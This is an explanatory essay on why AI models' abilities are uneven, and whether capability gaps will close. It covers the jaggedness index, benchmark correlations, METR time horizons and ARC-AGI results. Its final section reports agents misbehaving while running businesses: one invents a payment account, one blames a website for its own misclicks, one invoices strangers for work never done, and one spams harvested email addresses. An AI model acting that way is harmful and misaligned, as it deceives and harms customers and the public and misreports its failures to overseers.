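# Will AI's capability gaps close through scaling or self-improvement, and how long will its abilities stay uneven?

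## What is a capability gap, and why are AI models called jagged?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do some things better than experts and fail at others that most people find easy. Some researchers expect these weak spots to disappear soon, as companies train larger models or AI takes over the work of improving AI. Others expect them to last, because models have so far become good mainly where their makers had plenty of data, put in a lot of work and could get reliable feedback.

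Two examples from November 2026 show the extremes of AI's abilities. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems with AI*). The proof runs to millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the organisation behind Lean and a second mathematical body declared "full confidence" in it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by a team at Google DeepMind, is a test made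 of deliberately easy questions. One question is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong.

A capability gap is a task, or a kind of task, at which a model does clearly worse than people. One mistake about mugs does not establish a gap, since people make silly mistakes too. On the DeepMind test as a whole, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did better than people. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. The human raters, who had pen and paper but no calculator, scored 90.8% on the 136 questions from which the researchers derived the other 408. The gap appears only when the results are broken down by kind of question. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

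The gap was much wider on a second test. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as which way the wind is blowing. People scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Elorian is a start-up that works on machine vision, so it stands to gain from such a result. It published its figures in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

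Jaggedness describes the whole profile of a model's abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define it by comparison with a human population and propose an index that expresses it as one number. Nobody is equally good at everything, so a model with strengths and weaknesses similar to people's would count as smooth. A model that was worse than people at every task by the same margin would also count as smooth, although it would have gaps everywhere. A model that beat people narrowly at some tasks and enormously at others would be jagged but have no gaps. Some of the disagreement about the future comes from confusing jaggedness with capability gaps.

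### Unable, unreliable or unused

Someone who says that AI "can't do" a job may mean that the model always fails at it, that it sometimes fails, or that nobody has deployed it for that job, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

One of Elorian's questions is whether two more white books would fit on a long shelf of bound law journals, shown in an image. They would fit in the existing gaps, but leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged the shelf too full in three out of three attempts. The models seem simply unable to answer this question correctly, and asking again does not help.

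To measure unreliability, Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of every question, which differed in names, order or layout but not in difficulty, and gave each version to each model six times. From the results, they calculated the share of questions for which a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in all. That share was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single tries, but its share was only 63.0% (refusals to answer lowered its score by about four points).

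Much of such a drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets sixteen answers in a row right with probability 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or about 85%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its 97.8% accuracy per try would have given it a score of about 70%. Its real score was far higher, so its mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models in the test, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

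Extra thinking time separates the two problems further. Current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. When Kelly and colleagues raised the setting for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its sixteen-in-a-row score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Evidently the model could already do the arithmetic but did it unreliably, and more reasoning did little to correct its misreading of images.

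How much unreliability matters depends on the job. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) points out that one success is enough when the result is easy to check, as with a proof, but one failure can be catastrophic when a mistake does irreversible harm. A model that handles payments has to get every one right, while the Riemann proof only had to come out right once.

Some obstacles to using AI would remain even if models were more capable. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, redid twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of the medical evidence on a question. The work took two days instead of an estimated twelve work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But a person still had to finish the job because the model could not access supplementary files or email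 authors for unpublished data. Mollick's other example is drug development, where clinical trials need real patients, who take time to recruit however fast AI proposes new compounds.

So the absence of AI from a workplace is weak evidence of a capability gap, and a direct trial is better evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the top two models in Epoch's own ranking of general capability.

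### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The observation that machines have uneven abilities is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning required relatively little computation, while low-level perception required a great deal. A machine could therefore be superhuman at some tasks but struggle with others that seem basic, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Morris and colleagues, who trace this history, cite GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a later example. It could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but could not reliably do simple sums.

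In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that AI's uneven abilities keep surprising people because they judge difficulty by their own experience. They assume that whatever is hard for them must be hard for anything, but what they find hard depends on how they evolved. Seeing, for example, feels effortless because humans evolved to do it. This explanation cannot be complete. As Coey objects, AI has steadily caught up on several skills that the ancestral environment rewarded, including recognising faces and producing language.

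The use of "jagged" to describe AI dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues studied how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers. They called the boundary between tasks AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier", because which side a task fell on bore no relation to how hard it seemed to people. Toner notes in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, then popularised the term. Karpathy's own phrase was "jagged intelligence", which puts the emphasis on the model rather than the tasks.

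Moravec's pattern is still visible in the DeepMind test. The models did best on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The human raters did worst on the mathematical questions and on those about reasoning and language (76% and 77%), and best on vision (84%). The two groups answered different sets of questions, all written to trip models up, so we can compare the order of the categories but not the percentages.

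### How a model is made

A language model is essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token is to come next.

The first stage of training, pre-training, sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token throughout an enormous amount of text and other data. At each point, the training program checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and goes on to the next stretch of text.

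*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a toy case to show how guessing the next token can produce skill beyond imitation. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a square grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, a blank for the empty square, and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 symbols of a sentence give the starting position, and each later one names the tile to move. A model that could continue such sentences correctly from any starting position would, in effect, be solving the puzzle.

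Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires a supply of tasks and a grader that is easy to run at scale and hard to game. For verifiable tasks, a computer can grade thousands of attempts without anyone reading them, because a program passes or fails its tests and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. For other work, developers build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets with a scoring rule. Toner credits RL with the rapid progress in mathematics and coding. By contrast, no grader can quickly judge a business strategy.

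A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can use what a user tells it during a task, but it does not lastingly improve at a job by doing it, as a new employee would. This missing ability is called continual learning, and Mollick considers its absence a major source of jaggedness.

Scaling means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. In pre-training, scaling improves prediction across everything the training text covers, so people hope it will improve weak areas along with strong ones. Developers can also scale RL by running more attempts on more tasks, but the benefit there depends on transfer, which is how much practice on some tasks improves a model on others it never practised. Morris and colleagues suggest that more pre-training data may make a model's abilities more even, while RL on verifiable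 tasks may make them more jagged. They propose measuring this but report no result.

### The two positions

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which is in turn better at building AI.

Those who expect the gaps to close soon rely on scaling, on this loop, or on both. The best-known illustration of their view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It plots growing computing power against a scale on which GPT-2 is a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and continues the line to an automated AI researcher. The argument is that AI could then do the research needed to fix whatever it is still bad at. The Riemann proof strengthened this view for some. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has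 argued for decades that AI is dangerous, warned that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

A milder version, which One Useful Thing attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo, is that AI will stay uneven but this won't matter. Human ability is roughly fixed and AI's is growing, so AI could be jagged without having gaps. For example, it may remain worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still run one better than any person.

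Toner doubts that automated research will repair every weakness, though her talk allows that the people who expect this may be right. She argues that AI may instead keep improving and still fail in ways that matter, partly because so much work is hard to grade. Mollick adds that even a small remaining weakness can stop AI from taking over a whole job. Others question how much AI's most impressive results prove. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but stresses that it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. This is compatible with Alpöge's own report that Claude got ahead of him at the end, but it makes the proof poor evidence of what a model would achieve if left to choose its own direction.

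The two sides disagree less about the long run than their argument can suggest. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive well before then. She told ChinaTalk that she was not certain jaggedness would persist, and that fast and even progress was still possible, though not her best guess. Both sides also expect AI to keep improving fast at tasks that a computer can grade. They disagree about whether building better AI is itself such a task, and whether an AI that excelled at it could then master the work that nobody knows how to grade.

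## How is unevenness measured, and is it shrinking?

A model's raw scores cannot show how uneven it is, because results such as 13 out of 15 in a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles have no common unit. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a jaggedness index that expresses each score as a distance from the human average and then measures how widely those distances spread.

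### The jaggedness index

For each task, subtract the human average *μ* from the model's score *x* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much people's own scores vary:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 84% of people's scores.

The next step is to clip the results at a limit *C*, so that anything above *C* counts as *C* and anything below −*C* counts as −*C*. Morris and colleagues suggest setting *C* to 3. Without a limit, a single task at which computers are vastly superhuman would outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could make the index infinite.

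Finally, take the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all *N* tasks, where *m* is their average:

*J* = √[ Σ (*z* − *m*)² / *N* ]

*J* is 0 for a perfectly smooth model, and it cannot exceed *C*.

The paper's worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question contest for strong school mathematicians. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids.

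| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* scores. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The newer model's abilities are therefore more even, and its capability gap in visual reasoning has closed, since it now beats the average person on both tests.

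Part of that fall comes from the ceiling of the maths test. Full marks on AIME give a *z* of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room left to improve there and plenty on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. As any model approaches full marks on both tests, its *J* will drift towards 0.47, however far its mathematics has advanced beyond school contests. *J* will not reach 0 for such a model, because full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give a *z* of only 1.57.

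The limit *C* hides unevenness in a similar way. A model with scores of +10 and +4 is very lopsided, but with *C* = 3 both scores become 3, and *J* is 0 instead of 3. Clipping can also hide a change over time. If a model's mathematics score rose from +4 to +10 while its vision score stayed at −1, *J* would remain at 2. Coey thinks unevenness is growing in this way, because AI's best performance keeps rising while every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. A clipped index is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know about gaps, but it can't be used to test Coey's claim.

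The choice of tasks matters even more. Morris and colleagues use the two tests only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research. A fuller index would need a list of tasks, and they discuss several possible lists. Psychologists divide mental ability into ten to twenty categories, which is a manageable number, but a high score in one may not predict useful work. Lists of job skills are closer to real work but much longer. An American government list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills.

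Swapping a single task can change how uneven AI's abilities appear. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. An index that used clock reading instead of grid puzzles to represent vision would have shown a wide gap.

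### Which people?

In the example, the human average for AIME comes from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from a more general group. Most adults would solve few AIME questions, if any. Measured against them, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make *J* 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one. The index would still fall, but both values would be at least a third higher than in the example.

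The value of *z* depends on the comparison group's spread as well as its average. If specialists all score within a few points of each other, *σ* is small, and a modest difference between the model and the specialists produces a very large *z*. The people in these comparisons also work unaided. Giving either them or the model a calculator and a search engine would change the comparison.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, measures AI against a "well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a leading psychological theory of human cognition, and measures each with tests adapted from those designed for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. The paper still calls the models' profile "highly jagged", because they were strong on tasks that mainly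 required knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. That deficit is closely related to the lack of continual learning.

The total alone cannot show such a profile, because a score of 50% could mean half marks on all ten abilities or full marks on five and nothing on the other five. The rise from 27% to 57% is therefore good evidence of broad progress, but weak evidence about whether abilities have become more even. The project's website gives no scores for models newer than GPT-5, so it cannot show whether the profile has changed since.

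### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI) usually do well on others, so AI's abilities seem to develop less separately than these profiles might suggest. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The figure was almost as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79).

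Epoch used this regularity to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The formula behind it, as set out in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, assigns every model a capability *C* (unrelated to the limit *C* above) and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch fits these values to all the known scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One capability number per model reproduces the scores on dozens of benchmarks quite well.

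Principal component analysis measures more directly how far scores move together. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If the scores were unrelated, no sum would capture much. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the best sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Psychologists find a similar general factor in human test results, where it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

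Several other studies of AI models put the share higher than Epoch did. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found 65.6%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The most recent figure is from Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analysed a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. One component captured 79.4% of the variation among 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. All of these percentages are high, but their ranking means little because the methods differ.

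These correlations are also somewhat inflated. A model from 2019 scores lower than a model from 2025 on almost every task, so a sample that covers many years will show strong correlations even if models of the same age have different strengths. Krakauer removed the upward trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment with a slightly different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for Zhu's drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to very large. A general factor remains in both cases.

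The selection of benchmarks may inflate it too. Zhu left out the only benchmark that involved images because too few models had been tested on it, but many of the known gaps involve images. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build a cybersecurity index because its general collection contained almost none on that subject. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues more broadly that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing and that basic cognitive tasks need their own tests.

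The variation left after the general factor is small but follows a pattern. Models that scored high on Epoch's second component were relatively good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions on a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The pattern partly persisted into 2026. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), recent Claude models were still better at software than their general index would predict, but the two newest were within a point of the prediction in mathematics.

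Zhu tested whether such extra dimensions help predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks that imitate paid or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This modest advantage reversed when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction methods.

Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor, which lead to different forecasts. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce the same correlations, but Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's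 focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, weak areas will keep improving only while developers keep working on each one.

### Why a general factor does not rule out gaps

Suppose three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on a maths test and 10, 25 and 40 on a test of reading clocks. People average 50 on the maths test and 90 on the clock test. The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation. Yet the newest model scores 40 points above people at maths and 50 points below them at reading clocks.

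Factor analysis compares models with one another. It first subtracts the models' average on each test, which removes any information about how they stand relative to people. If all three clock scores were 50 points higher, the factor would be the same, even though the newest model would then read clocks as well as a person. The general factor is therefore evidence about whether models improve together, but a human baseline is needed to tell whether gaps exist.

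For the same reason, people do not fit on the ECI scale alongside models. In the formula, a higher capability means a higher predicted score on every benchmark. An ordinary adult reads clocks better than the best models in the Stanford comparison but would do much worse than them on Olympiad problems, so no single capability number for the adult can produce both results.

Unevenness can also persist within a single ability. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of mostly 2024 and 2025 models to produce as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could for each of 155 scientific questions. Models that did well on a similar test of general creativity tended to do well here (correlation 0.76). But the stronger models varied more from question to question, producing many ideas for some and very few for others. Some of this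 variation is expected when the count has no upper limit, because a model that never produces many ideas has little room to vary. The study also had no human baseline, and people might vary just as much.

### Are the weak areas catching up?

AI's weak areas have been improving fast, but there is little evidence that, as a group, they are catching up with its strong ones. The fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91 shows that the weaker area is catching up on one pair of tests. The broader evidence is mixed, and some of it is old.

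Krakauer argues that models have become less alike. On four benchmarks, the main component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically to reason at length. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to establish a second factor statistically. Another problem is that once most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had a strong general factor, so the decline Krakauer describes has not obviously continued.

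Epoch has separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but it rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. It warns that they therefore cannot show whether one field has progressed faster than another over the long run.

The most direct comparison of trends comes from METR, which evaluates how much work AI systems can do on their own. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself often finishes much faster.

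METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress had clearly slowed.

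When two fields improve at the same rate, whether the gap between them grows depends on the measure. If AI's horizon is 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, and both double every four months, a year later they will be 800 and 16 minutes. The ratio will still be 50 to 1, but the difference will have grown from 98 minutes to 784. Computer use will also still be almost two years behind, because it needs between five and six doublings to reach software's level. The self-driving horizon takes 20 months to double, and a field that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so even the ratio between them grows.

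There is no neutral way to choose between ratio, difference and delay. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has meaningful equal intervals, so moving from 4 to 6 out of 10 on a test may be a small advance in ability or an enormous one. The objection also applies to the jaggedness index, which treats one standard deviation in a maths contest as equal to one standard deviation on visual puzzles. It applies less to a simple count of gaps, because stretching or squeezing a scale changes the distance between a model and a typical person but not which of them is ahead.

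METR's estimates are rough, as its researchers stress. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so the researchers estimated how long the tasks take people. The researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on one set of maths problems. Where only an overall score was available, they assumed a rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. Poor tools may account for part of AI's weakness in computer use, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that one benchmark's creators examined.

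The comparison also dates from July 2025, and its models are far behind those of December 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose last listed update was in May 2026, still relies on it for fields other than software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, a horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

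The human timings come from skilled professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but no background knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the project would probably be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that employee's work. Precision has also become a problem as the strongest models outgrow the tests in the field that METR measures best. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

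METR had data on very few fields where AI has short time horizons, so it could not tell whether weak areas generally catch up or stagnate. It also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than the corresponding real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose results are hard to check. If it didn't, AI's strong areas have been moving further ahead of this work, which benchmarks cover least.

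## How fast have weaknesses closed once they were named?

Some weaknesses have closed surprisingly quickly after someone pointed them out. On one test of abstract reasoning, the best score rose from 3% to almost full marks in 18 months, and on its successor a similar rise took less than six months. More basic failures, such as misreading pictures, have closed more slowly, and the models that testers have put in charge of new businesses have so far lost money.

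### Puzzles, games and exam questions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, designs tests on which people do well and AI does badly. Its ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those of ARC-AGI-1, but harder. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. Between two and ten people tried each one, so a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper in which Chollet and colleagues presented the test.

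ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, but the leading models of the time scored under 1%. The foundation later reviewed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

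The table shows what happened next. Most of its figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the November standard-setup scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – | – |
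| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down between moves. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses the history of a long game so that the model can go on using it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with the two settings switched on, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

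Whether this counts as cheating depends on where the extra software comes from. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now reports both a standard score, which compares all models under the same conditions, and an adapted score, which is a better guide to what a product can do.

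In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored at least 96.7% at every level with the adapted setup, but never above 62.7% with the standard one. So the model could work out the games, and its remaining trouble was largely in carrying over what it had worked out. The adapted setup does not explain the whole rise, because the best score from an OpenAI model with the standard setup also rose, from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September.

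With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in number of moves. This number measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game. ARC Prize adds that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks.

Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. Most people could answer very few of its questions, so a low score is a capability gap only by comparison with specialists in their own fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 had tools and the models of early 2025 did not, so the comparison somewhat overstates how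 much the models themselves improved.

### Lines, clocks and buttons

Toner began her October 2025 talk with more ordinary failures. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

The closest evidence from late 2026 is Google DeepMind's test of easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra made so few mistakes on that test that it may well manage the crossing-lines task. Most other models are still weak at looking carefully and counting.

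Stanford's AI Index, which covered models older than GPT-6, still reported a gap in clock reading. Newer models may read clocks better, but a broader weakness in vision remained in October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored far below people on Elorian's questions about what a picture implies.

Toner's example of a clicking failure comes from AI Village, a project in which several models, each with its own computer, are given a common goal. When the goal was to sell merchandise online, Google's Gemini made some sales and then wrote a blog post complaining of technical bugs, including a "publish" button that did not respond. According to an editor's note, the button worked, but Gemini's clicks had been missing it.

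Models have evidently become better at clicking accurately since then. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra recorded the coordinates of each control and then used them, though a simple game board is much easier to click on accurately than a cluttered web page. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the new models' improvements. By December 2026 models were setting up online shops without human help, which would be hard if they could not click buttons reliably. More accurate clicking does not correct Gemini's other mistake, which was to blame the website for its own error.

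### From an office fridge to a business

Toner's last example was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop was a fridge with a payment terminal. Claude, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. It passed up an offer of $100 for $15 worth of drinks, sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. It once told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

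Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but thought that a better setup and more intelligent models could fix most of the failures. That forecast held up in the second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. In that phase Anthropic gave Claudius software to track customers and added machines in New York, London and elsewhere in San Francisco. Because Anthropic kept changing the system, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model.

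Other testers have since tried harder versions of the job. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs put a Gemini-based agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human baristas to do the physical work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed, and on some days forgot to order bread. After about four weeks the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, part of it on setup. Andon Labs suspects that Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could consider at one time, which is a memory problem like the one in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

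*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) tested models without the premises and passing customers that a café has. The start-up gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done (the testers cancelled them), and xAI's Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every model chose to stay idle for most of the run, one of them for over 40 hours at a stretch.

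Andon Labs ran a stricter version from 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal's (2026) *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* explains that the rules banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 businesses lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of about $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

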